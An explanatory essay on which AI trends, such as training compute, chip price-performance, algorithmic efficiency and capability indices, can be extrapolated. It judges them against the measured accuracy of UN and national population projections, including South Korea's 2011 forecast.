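# Which AI trends can be extrapolated, judged by the accuracy of population projections

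## What it means to extrapolate a trend

Extrapolating a trend means projecting it forward on the assumption that its past rate of change will continue. Much forecasting of artificial intelligence (AI) works this way. Researchers take a quantity that has been measured over several years, such as the computing power used to train the largest models, calculate its average growth rate, and apply that rate to future years. For example, Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit that compiles much of the data in this field, found that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. In 2024 it recommended the same rate as the baseline for future growth, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

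How far to trust such a baseline depends on the series and on the horizon, which is the number of years between the forecast and the date it refers to. Demographers have faced this problem for much longer than AI researchers and have spent decades measuring the errors in their projections. A population projection calculates future population from assumed births, deaths and migration, and it is the standard example of a long-range forecast that mostly comes true.

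### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithms

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each period. If it starts at 1 and grows fivefold a year, it reaches 5 after one year, 25 after two and 3,125 after five. Linear growth adds a constant amount each period, so a quantity that starts at 1 and gains 5 a year reaches only 26 after five years.

The same growth can be expressed as a doubling time, which is ln 2 / ln *g* years for a series that multiplies by *g* each year. With *g* = 5, the doubling time is 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Conversely, the yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the number of doublings in a year. A series that doubles every 9 months has 12/9 doublings a year, so it multiplies by 2 to the power 1.33, or about 2.5, each year.

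On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. Each tenfold increase is one order of magnitude. Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale, and extrapolating it means extending the line. The slope is the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the quantity grows each year, so fivefold annual growth has a slope of about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The first three rows below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with data to November 2026. The last row is simple arithmetic, included for comparison.

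| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |
| A population that grows by 1 percent a year | 1.01× | 70 years | 0.004 |

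("Frontier" models are the leading ones at any given time.)

When growth is fast, a small uncertainty about the rate soon becomes a large uncertainty about the total. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 4× to 6× for its estimate of fivefold annual growth. After one year, the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 1.5. After five years, the low end gives 1,024 times the starting value and the high end gives 7,776 times, a more than sevenfold difference. For a demographer with the same relative uncertainty, unsure whether a population will grow by 0.8 or 1.2 percent a year, the difference after five years is about 2 percent.

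### The four AI series

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed.) The main source is the database in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which covers more than 3,700 models going back to 1950. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its staff estimate it. If they know enough about the model's design, they count operations. For a standard language model, the total is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), times the number of training examples, times the number of passes through the data. Otherwise, they calculate it from the chips' speed and the training time. For example, ImageGPT, an image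 model from 2020, took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. Real training runs reach only part of the peak speed, and assuming 30 percent here gives a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. When the hardware is also secret, staff can infer compute from a model's test scores. Epoch AI warns against using estimates made this way to study how scores depend on compute, since the reasoning would be circular.

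**Price-performance** is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. It is commonly measured in two units. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses FLOP/s per dollar for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work, at a precision of 32 bits per number. Using a fixed precision keeps old and new chips comparable but leaves out the speed that newer chips gain by using fewer bits per number. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the bits in each number, so a chip that does 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second and costs $25,000 rates 6.4 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar. It then averages over all the AI chips sold in a quarter, weighted by spending. The average measures what buyers as a group got for their money, which can be well below what the best chip on the market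 offers. The speeds come from specification sheets. For Google and Amazon, which design chips largely for their own use, the prices are what the companies pay their manufacturing partners.

**Algorithmic efficiency** is how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of ability. If a 2026 method matches a 2025 model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Researchers have to infer this ratio by comparing models of different dates and sizes. An older Epoch AI dashboard, *Machine Learning Trends*, put progress in language models at the equivalent of doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months, or multiplying it by 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year, so if compute grew fivefold and efficiency tripled in a year, effective compute would rise fifteenfold. Algorithmic efficiency is easy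 to confuse with the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. That is the price of running a model, and cheaper chips or thinner profit margins can lower it without any change in training efficiency.

**Scores on tests of ability** make up the remaining series. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored as the percentage a model gets right. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, when top scores come so near the maximum that the test no longer separates models. A capability index is meant to get round this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, draws on 41 benchmarks and links them through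 models that have taken several of the same tests.

The index borrows its mathematics from school testing, where pupils often sit different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α a slope that governs how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the marks. One of the benchmarks, the puzzle test ARC-AGI, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A rise in capability from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 25 to 72 percent, while by the same formula a rise from 170 to 180 would add only about half a percentage point. That flattening is saturation, and it is why a straight line through raw scores soon goes wrong.

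Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. These numbers are conventions, like the 0 and 100 degrees Celsius assigned to water's freezing and boiling points, so a model that scores 150 is not 15 percent more capable than one that scores 130. Growth in the index is measured in points per year rather than doubling times.

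### How demographers build a population projection

The UN's first projections, in 1951, were extrapolations of much the same kind as those now common in AI. They covered the world and eleven regions, and according to the UN Population Division they rested on a mathematical model of the growth rate. In the 1960s the Division changed to a method that treats births, deaths and migration separately, and it still uses that method. The identity underneath is

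population next year = population now + births − deaths + net migration

with net migration meaning arrivals less departures.

Demographers project a population age by age. Suppose a country has 100,000 women aged 30 on 1 January. If one in a thousand dies during the year and 500 more arrive than leave, the country has 100,400 women aged 31 on the following 1 January. If women of 30 bear 100 children per thousand, the group also adds 10,000 births, and the surviving babies are counted at age 0. The demographer does this for both sexes at every age, then repeats the process for the next year. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) runs the calculation for 237 countries and areas, to the end of the century.

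This method is bookkeeping, and the UN Population Division points out that it is not a complete forecast on its own, because someone must first project fertility, mortality and migration. That step uses a more careful form of extrapolation, in which statistical models use each country's past levels and trends to generate a range of future paths for each component. The Division draws 2,000 such paths per country and derives its uncertainty ranges from their spread.

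A population projection carries forward people who are already alive, and at current life expectancies most of them will still be alive in three or four decades. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a US review of population forecasting, lists this inertia among the reasons that world projections do well. The people who will be 40 in 2050 have already been born, so a forecaster needs to guess only at deaths and migration to estimate their number. AI has some inertia too, since chips stay in use for years and large data centres take about two years to build. But last year's largest training run adds nothing to the size of this year's, which a developer has to decide on and pay for separately.

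Epoch AI splits the growth of training compute into components: more chips working in parallel, longer training, and better chips. This resembles the demographers' method in form, but no component has anything like an age structure to keep it steady.

### Three ways for a forecast to fail

Base error is the part of a forecast error that comes from a wrong estimate of the starting value. A forecaster who starts 10 percent too high and gets every later growth rate right will be 10 percent too high at every horizon. Even population counts can be wrong. The National Research Council notes that between 1951 and 1996 the UN revised its yearbook estimate of the 1950 world population seventeen times, thirteen of them upward.

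Starting values for training compute are much rougher. Epoch AI labels an entry "confident" when the true value probably lies within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" for a factor of 10 and "speculative" for a factor of 31. Its entry for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is "speculative". Errors of this size matter less than they would in demography because training compute grows so fast. At five times a year, a factor of 3 is about eight months of growth and a factor of 31 is a little over two years. Fitting a trend through many models also averages out some of the error, except where the estimates share a mistake.

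Random fluctuation is the ordinary variation in a series' growth around its average. Volatility is the typical size of that variation from year to year, measured in logarithms because they treat a shortfall and a matching recovery as equal. Suppose a series that averages fivefold growth a year grows 4× one year and 6.25× the next. Over the two years it grows 25-fold, exactly on trend, so a forecaster who took the weak year for the new normal would have been wrong. On a logarithmic scale, the two departures from the average are the same size, about 0.1 orders of magnitude.

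A structural break is a lasting change in the growth rate, so the error in a forecast that follows the old trend keeps growing. The ECI probably had one in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the top score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. A projection of 6 points a year from that month would be 16 points too low after two years and would fall another 8 behind each year after that. In demography, projections made after 1970 assumed that Soviet life expectancy would keep rising, but it stayed roughly level for the rest of the century.

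A fluctuation and a break in a trend look the same at first. Chip price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then by close to 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Epoch AI treats this as growth in spurts, one for each generation of chips, and fits a single rate of 49 percent a year to the whole period. That reading is plausible, but twelve quarters of data are too few to rule out a real acceleration. Statisticians can test whether two growth rates fit a series better than one, but the test needs enough data on both sides of the suspected break, and the forecast has usually failed by the time that data exists.

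### Why population is the comparison

Nobody can score a forecast before its date arrives. The National Research Council's reviewers could not check the accuracy of recent population forecasts for this reason, so they went back to projections from as early as the 1950s. The UN's 2024 revision of its population projections was its twenty-eighth since 1951, and for decades each round has included separate projections for individual countries. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of forecasts with later estimates, at horizons from a few years to several decades. These comparisons show how error grows with the horizon and which kinds of population are hard to project, although the countries are not fully independent tests because neighbours often change together.

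AI has nothing comparable. Epoch AI's compute data go back to 1950, but it did not publish its estimate of fourfold yearly growth since 2010 until 2022, so an extrapolation made then can be checked against only four years of data. The chip price series begins in 2023. Demographers also have a couple of hundred countries to compare, while AI has only one frontier, so a single surprise can make every forecast of a series wrong at once.

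## Four views on which AI trends will hold

The record of AI forecasts is too short to show which series to trust, so forecasters argue about what produces each one. Some trust the inputs, meaning spending, chips and training compute. Others put more faith in measures of what models can do. Sceptics think neither kind of series can be extrapolated far. A newer argument is that forecasts based on past growth rates will be too low because AI now speeds up AI research. A forecaster can hold more than one of these views. Epoch AI, for instance, publishes both the main compute data and the best-known capability index.

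### Steady inputs

Epoch AI writes that the story of AI progress "is dominated by scale". More compute, power and data have consistently led to better models, and the growth in scale looks "set to continue through 2030".

Part of the case is that inputs can be seen in advance, because a company has to arrange chips, a building and a power supply well before it can train a much larger model. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit) by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of the largest site known in November 2026. Counting data centres under construction is the closest AI forecasters come to counting people who have already been born. It is less reliable, because a company can delay a building or use it to serve customers instead of training models.

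Ajeya Cotra made the boldest use of steady inputs in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation. She wanted to know when developers would have enough compute to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person across most mental work. Scott Alexander, a blogger who followed the debate from the start, retells the method in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). In simplified form it is

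years to wait = log(R / C) / log(g)

where R is the effective compute that AGI requires, C is what developers can use now, and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Three trends multiply together to give g: spending, hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra took her values of R from biology and averaged five guesses. One used the computing done by a human brain. An extreme one used all the computing done by animal brains over evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

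The method can tolerate wild-looking guesses about R because the wait for AGI depends on the logarithm of the gap between R and C. If that gap is twelve orders of magnitude and effective compute grows fourfold a year, the wait is 20 years. If AGI turns out to need ten times more compute than that, the wait grows by less than two years. Alexander calls this a bet on progress being "smooth and measurable" and thinks it has mostly proved right, although Cotra's headline date now looks about twenty years too late.

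In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010. They reached that speed in 2008, according to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). An error of two years is very good for a forecast made more than twenty years ahead. But Moravec also estimated that the human brain does about 10 trillion operations a second, and concluded that human-level AI would arrive at around the same time. It didn't, so the accuracy of his hardware forecast is weak evidence that forecasts of ability will be accurate.

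### Measures of ability as the steadier series

That gap between inputs and results is one reason to extrapolate ability directly. A model's ability depends on compute, algorithms, data and much else, and developers who run short of one can look for gains in another. A forecaster who extends a trend in ability doesn't need to know which method will produce next year's improvement. Alexander writes that whatever scale researchers have used for models, "the measurement has mostly worked in a predictable way".

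Combining many tests should also average out luck. If the yearly departures of different benchmarks from their trends were independent and equal in size, an average of *n* benchmarks would be 1/√*n* as volatile as one. For the 41 benchmarks in the ECI, that is less than a sixth. The ECI is more elaborate than an average, but the same reasoning applies. However, the departures are not fully independent, because a new training method often raises scores on many tests at once. If the departures of every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.3, the average of 41 would be 56 percent as volatile as one, and adding more tests could not bring that below about 55 percent.

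The break in the ECI when reasoning models arrived shows the problem. Epoch AI still describes training compute since 2020 with a single growth rate, so in that case the output, the ECI, was less steady than the input. The index has risen in a nearly straight line since the break, so its users can reasonably argue that a trend with one break in a few years is still usable.

The other popular measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out tasks on their own. Its staff estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's "time horizon", which is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast. The result is in minutes or hours, so it has a meaning outside the test and isn't capped at 100 percent.

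The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its main model on METR's measure to predict the arrival of what it calls an Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By August the group was looking for alternatives. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the task-length method "serviceable" but said it had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend bends upwards as effective compute grows, and the answer can change the forecast a great deal.

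The group now favours coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. If engineers work 1.2 times as fast with AI, doubling that quantity once takes them to 1.4 times, and doubling it again takes them to 1.8. Uplift is closer than a test score to what the forecasters want to predict, but it is hard to measure well, and much of the data consists of companies' own reports. METR has similar doubts about tests in general, and one aim in its *Progress Report* (2025) is to "better understand how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities".

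### Short, concentrated and loosely measured trends

Sceptics of extrapolation object that a forecast with many parts can depend almost entirely on one that nobody has measured well. They don't necessarily expect AI progress to be slow, and several expected it to be faster than the models predicted.

In Cotra's formula, for example, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moved the date by less than two years, but if effective compute grows eightfold a year rather than fourfold, the wait drops from 20 years to 13. The blogger nostalgebraist objected to her report on similar grounds. In Alexander's summary, a seemingly complicated model "could actually hinge on one or two parameters". Nostalgebraist thought the crucial one was Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser computer chips. Alexander found this unconvincing, since every forecast has background assumptions,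 including that no meteor hits the Earth first. Nostalgebraist's criticism of the estimate for algorithmic progress, made almost in passing, was much stronger. Cotra had written that, of her four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress", and had relied mostly on one paper about image classifiers.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, added that the model was overconfident because it treated chip prices and algorithmic efficiency as fixed values when it should have used ranges that change over time. Ranges would have made the final date more uncertain and might also have shown earlier which parameter mattered most.

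A short series adds the problem that very different curves can fit it. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, AI 2027, came with a forecast that gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of task length took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the total time for all later doublings is bounded:

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, task length becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A curve like that can be a fair approximation for a year or two. But critics objected that METR had only eleven data points at the time, and that other curves fitted them about as well and gave quite different forecasts. The forecasters replied that a model should include a best guess for every relevant factor, and asked what better alternative people had for making decisions. That is a fair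 question, but a guess about the curve's shape could determine the forecast here.

AI trends also depend on few decision-makers, whereas national birth rates depend on the choices of millions of separate households. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an older essay by the writer Gwern, argues that governments could slow progress by regulating chip factories, because manufacturing is so centralised and the leading factories are so expensive. Demand is concentrated too. Epoch AI attributes the exceptional growth in AI computing capacity in 2023 to a surge in purchases, led by one chip, the H100, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Quarterly additions to capacity grew roughly sixfold that year, and their growth rate has since fallen by more than half.

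Yudkowsky's objection is more fundamental, because better data would not answer it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, written partly as an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy, he separates three things that determine when AGI arrives: available computing power, knowledge of how to build AI, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of that knowledge. He thinks the first "appears steady when graphed", the second is much harder to graph, and people know almost nothing about the third. A precise projection of computing power can't make up for ignorance of the other two.

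He also argued that Cotra's model assumed too much continuity. Three decades, he wrote, is "enough time for some big paradigm shifts", and researchers actively search for routes that need less compute. He thought they would probably find a different way to use compute, rather than a more efficient version of the same one. Alexander thinks no shift on that scale had happened by 2026. Others count reasoning models as one, because these models use much more compute after training. The two sides disagree partly about how large a change has to be to count as a new paradigm.

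### Faster progress because AI does the research

Yudkowsky had raised another objection to smooth curves in about 2004, when he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why Moore's law would stay on the same track once AIs could do research faster than people. Kurzweil answered that the AIs' faster research would keep it on track. In his later account, Yudkowsky said this got causation backwards. He argued that "Moore's Law is a phenomenon produced by human cognition", so replacing the human researchers should change the curve.

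The AI Futures Project now thinks the change has begun. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. The size of the effect surprised the forecasters, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November at under 4 percent.

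The group argues that if the recent pace continues, a forecast based on the older average is already too slow, and that if better AI also makes research faster, the pace itself will rise. For example, a level of ability that is 24 months away at the old pace is 12 months away at double that pace. If the pace then rises to 2.5 times the old one after six months, that level is less than 11 months away. Several of the group's extrapolations leave out AI's effect on research and still point to AI that can replace the best human researchers within two years, so its members think those methods err on the slow side.

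Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in compute, the ordinary explanation for faster progress, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. He adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had "multiple plausible interpretations".

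The group's own record is another reason for caution. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), its update of December 2025, moved full automation of coding years later than AI 2027 had, in large part because the forecasters expected less from early research speed-ups. Within a year they had changed their minds again. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but it does suggest that the size of the speed-up is hard to pin down, and this view depends on it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz largely agrees with the group. Even so, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, allows that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could appear, or that the labs could choose to stop. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

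### The questions in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as accurate. A forecast of training compute that is half the true value has a 50 percent error, which would be very large for a population projection. But if compute is growing fivefold a year, the forecast is only about five months behind. Moravec's hardware forecast was accurate by either standard, yet anyone who used it to predict when human-level AI would arrive was badly wrong.

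Even people who expect rapid progress disagree about whether compute growth can outlast its limits. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which would multiply them by more than 500 in five years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in both training compute and human research labour to slow, before allowing for any help from AI. If they are right, Kurzweil's answer becomes more interesting, because research done by AI could partly replace the missing growth and leave the overall trend looking much the same.

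People also disagree about whether the spurts in chip price-performance matter. The spurts matter little over twenty years if new generations of chips keep arriving, but a two-year forecast can be badly wrong if it starts just before or just after a new chip comes out.

Algorithmic efficiency may not be a single measurable quantity. Yudkowsky argued that if better algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years, then programmers with only the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the Go program of 2016, with 8 to 16 times its computing power. He thought this absurd. If the old methods could not have produced some abilities at any affordable scale, then a single yearly rate misdescribes the progress, even if it fits the years between breakthroughs.

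A capability index based on test scores can keep rising after its older benchmarks saturate if someone keeps adding harder ones, but the new tests also change what the index measures. Task length has no such ceiling, but it varies greatly with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is around 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's own set of tasks. The author had expected it to be about four times longer.

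Finally, errors in the separate parts of a forecast may cancel or compound. Suppose the yearly growth factors for spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency are each 1.2 times what a forecaster assumed. After ten years, effective compute will be 237 times the forecast, or only 6 times if one of the three errors goes the other way. Alexander writes that Cotra's smaller errors "all shared the same direction". Yudkowsky thinks at least one such error was predictable, because knowledge of how to build AI accumulates and is rarely lost. An estimate of the compute required that assumes today's methods will therefore usually be too high.

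## How accurate population projections have been

In 1958 the UN projected a world population of 6.28 billion for the year 2000. By 1998 it put the figure for 2000 at 6.06 billion, so the 1958 projection was 3.6 percent too high. The National Research Council evaluated a series of UN forecasts for 2000, the latest from 1996, and found errors of 1 to 7 percent. Only the 1968 forecast was off by more than 4 percent, and some national censuses undercount their populations by about 4 percent.

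All of these forecasts were too high, mainly because fertility in several countries fell faster than the UN expected. In 1968 the UN expected women to be having 3.3 children each by the late 1990s, but the true figure was about 2.8. It forecast a world population of 6.49 billion for 2000. The error is larger as a share of growth than as a share of the total, because the total includes the population the world already had in 1965. The UN expected the world to gain 3.2 billion people between 1965 and 2000, and it gained about 2.7 billion.

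Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) extends the comparison to 2020. Most UN projections since 1968 were within 1 or 2 percent of the latest estimates, and none was off by more than 5 percent. The National Research Council found a 7 percent error in the 1968 forecast. Part of the difference arises because the UN has raised its estimate of the 2000 population since 1998. Uncertainty about the actual population also limits how precisely forecast errors can be measured. In 2023, the UN and US Census Bureau estimates of that year's world population differed by 0.8 percent, or 66 million people.

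The 1958 projection was out by only 3.6 percent, but a footnote to the same article says that projections from the 1950s were often out by more than 10 percent. Keilman (1998) explains the difference in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* The UN published three world forecasts in that decade. In those of 1951 and 1955, it started with too few people and assumed too little growth. China's 1953 census then led it to add 100 million people to its starting figure for China, about 4 percent of the world total at the time, and to assume much lower death rates. The 1958 forecast includes these corrections and was far more accurate than the earlier two.

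The 1958 forecast was probably lucky too. It came closer to the 2000 population than the 1968 forecast did, even though it was made ten years earlier. But the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, whose work the National Research Council cites, found that the UN's growth-rate forecasts from the late 1960s had only two-thirds the error of those from the late 1950s.

### Error at each horizon

A handful of world totals can't show how error grows with the horizon. For that, the National Research Council compared projections for individual countries with the UN's 1998 estimates. It used nine sets of projections, which the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau made between 1972 and 1994. For *n* countries, the mean absolute percentage error is

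(100 / *n*) × Σ |projected − actual| / actual

Every country counts equally in this average, so a miss in Djibouti matters as much as one in China.

| Horizon (years) | Mean country error | Median country error (approximate) | Mean error from continuing the previous five years' growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.3% | – | 0% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 2% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 4% | 5.7% |
| 15 | 9.4% | 6% | 9.4% |
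| 20 | 12.2% | 8% | 14.5% |
| 25 | 14.2% | 10% | 18.9% |
| 30 | 17.2% | 12% | 22.6% |

The mean error starts at about 3 percent and rises by roughly 2.5 percentage points for each additional five years projected. The medians are lower because a minority of very bad projections raises the mean. At ten years, projections for 8 out of 10 countries were within 10 percent of the later estimate. At 30 years, 1 in 10 projections was more than 30 percent too high and another 1 in 10 was more than 20 percent too low. The 30-year figures are less reliable than the rest because they come from only two sets of projections, made in 1972 and 1973.

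The last column shows the errors from the demographic method most like the way people usually forecast AI. The Council's analysts took each country's growth rate over the previous five years and carried it forward. At short horizons this looks better than the professional projections, but the comparison is unfair because the analysts used the 1998 estimates as their starting populations and so had no base error. Once they allowed for that, extrapolation, which ignores births, deaths and migration, had about one and a half times the professionals' error at 20 years. Population growth rates change slowly enough for crude extrapolation to work tolerably well over a decade or so.

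Demographers don't seem to have become much better at projecting population since the 1970s. The UN's ten-year error fell from 9.3 percent for its 1973 projections to 6.5 percent for those of 1980, and was 6.7 percent for those of 1984. Recent forecasts of any given year are more accurate than old ones largely because they were made closer to that year. Keilman notes that detailed studies of a few industrialised countries found only a weak link between more sophisticated methods and better accuracy.

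Errors in the starting population matter most in short projections. According to the National Research Council, they explain at least 60 percent of the bias in a five-year projection, about 20 percent at 20 years and about 10 percent at 30. In a single country, these errors can be enormous. Nigeria's census of November 1991 counted 88 million people, when demographers had expected 123 million. Every earlier projection for Nigeria was therefore badly wrong, however good its assumptions about the future had been. Even Italy, which has good statistics, counted almost a million fewer people in its census of around 1990 than its records of births and deaths had implied.

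### Small countries, migrants, and the very young and old

Projections are much more accurate for large countries than for small ones. The National Research Council found that projections 20 years ahead had a mean error of 19 percent for countries with fewer than a million people and 4 percent for those with more than 100 million. Forecasters give less attention to small countries, and a random event or a wave of migration can change a small population by a large percentage.

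Migration is the hardest component of population change to foresee. Projections for the Middle East and North Africa were the least accurate of any region. Its 25-year projections were off by almost 25 percent on average, and unexpected migration was an important reason. The National Research Council defines a "demographic quake" as a change of at least 2.5 percentage points in a country's annual growth rate from one five-year period to the next. A quake can turn fairly fast growth into decline, and a method that extrapolates past trends has little chance of predicting it.

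Keilman studied UN forecasts of age groups in seven regions, made between 1951 and 1988. To separate errors in the starting population from errors caused by wrong assumptions, he followed each group as it aged. In its early projections for Central America, for example, the UN started with 5 percent too many people aged 35 to 39 in 1950. The same error appears among people aged 40 to 44 in 1955, 45 to 49 in 1960, and so on. Subtracting it leaves the error caused by wrong assumptions about deaths and migration.

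He found the largest errors in age structure for the Soviet Union, Africa and Asia. The errors in the Soviet Union, Europe, North America and Oceania came mainly from wrong assumptions about fertility and mortality. In Asia the main cause was bad starting data, so better censuses would have fixed much of the problem there, but little of it in Europe.

Projections have been more accurate for the middle of the age range than for the young and the old. For major world regions, errors in the number of people between about 15 and 64 mostly stayed within 2 percent. For Europe and North America combined, though, UN projections made 15 years ahead had 12 percent too many children under five and 12 percent too few people aged 80 or over, because the UN expected more births than there were and expected old people to die sooner than they did. Some errors for individual industrialised countries were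 larger still, and Keilman concluded that those forecasts of age structure were useful for perhaps 10 to 15 years, "but certainly not longer". World totals look much more accurate because errors in different age groups can cancel out, but people planning schools or pensions need accurate numbers for particular age groups.

Local projections can be surprisingly accurate when they start from good data. In *Navigating demographic uncertainty*, Amcoff, Niedomysl and Phylactou checked projections that 26 of Sweden's major municipalities made between 2010 and 2022. The mean error in total population was 1.79 percent after five years and 3.29 percent after ten, less than half the ten-year error for countries in the table above. Sweden has high-quality population registers, so its municipalities start with a nearly correct count. As in other projections, errors were much larger for newborns than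 for the population as a whole. The municipalities also underestimated both arrivals and departures, and these errors partly offset each other in the total.

### Why the totals hold up

Population projections are accurate mainly because most of the people a forecaster starts with will still be alive decades later. The National Research Council cites a 1998 World Bank projection in which about half the people then alive would still be alive in 2050, when they would make up a third of the population. Over fifty years, then, the forecaster has to guess the number of people not yet born, who will make up the other two-thirds. Over ten or twenty years, that number is much smaller, so a wrong guess about fertility causes a smaller error.

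Inertia preserves mistakes as well. Keilman's surplus Central Americans stayed in the projections as they aged, and only new census data could remove them.

Projections of world totals are also more accurate because errors in different countries partly cancel. In the World Bank's 1972 projections for 2000, the average country error was 18 percent ignoring direction, but 8 percent when positive and negative errors could offset each other. The error in a world total is the average of the country errors weighted by population, so it depends mostly on the most populous countries, which forecasters project most accurately. At the time of the Council's review, countries with more than 100 million people held about 60 percent of the world's population.

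Errors cancel only when some forecasts are too high and others are too low. If fertility falls unexpectedly in many countries at once, most forecasts are too high, as they were for 2000.

Demographers also have a reasonable record of predicting broad trends in births and deaths, but fertility is harder to forecast than total population. Errors in projected fertility averaged 0.4 children per woman five years ahead and 0.8 twenty-five years ahead. In a country where women have two children each, an error of 0.8 is 40 percent. A projected population total can stay accurate for a long time despite an error like that, as South Korea's did.

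### South Korea's missing births

Statistics Korea's *Population Projections for Korea* (2011) projected 450,000 births for 2022 in its main forecast. It assumed a total fertility rate of 1.37, meaning that a woman would have 1.37 children if she went through life with that year's birth rates at each age. The actual rate was 0.78, with only 246,000 births, according to Asia Economy's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries*. Even the agency's pessimistic variant, with a rate of 1.00 and 320,000 births, was far too high.

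The agency had projected a total population of 51.69 million for 2022. The actual total was 51.67 million, according to Asia Economy's *South Korea's Population to Decline to 36 Million in 50 Years*. Each age group's actual number in the table below is the actual total multiplied by the group's share of the population. The Korea Times (2025) gives the share for children as 11.5 percent.

| South Korea in 2022 | Projected in 2011 | Actual | Error |
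| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children per woman | 1.37 | 0.78 | +76% |
| Births | 450,000 | 246,000 | +83% |
| People aged 0–14 | 6.79 million | 5.94 million | +14% |
| People aged 15–64 | 35.99 million | 36.74 million | −2% |
| People aged 65 and over | 8.91 million | 8.99 million | −1% |
| Total population | 51.69 million | 51.67 million | +0.03% |

The population forecast was almost perfect even though the fertility forecast was among the worst on record, mostly because populations change slowly. The 450,000 projected births were less than 1 percent of the population, so the total would have been off by less than 1 percent even if no babies had been born that year. By 2022, the shortfall in births had left South Korea with about 850,000 fewer children than projected, or 1.6 percent of its population.

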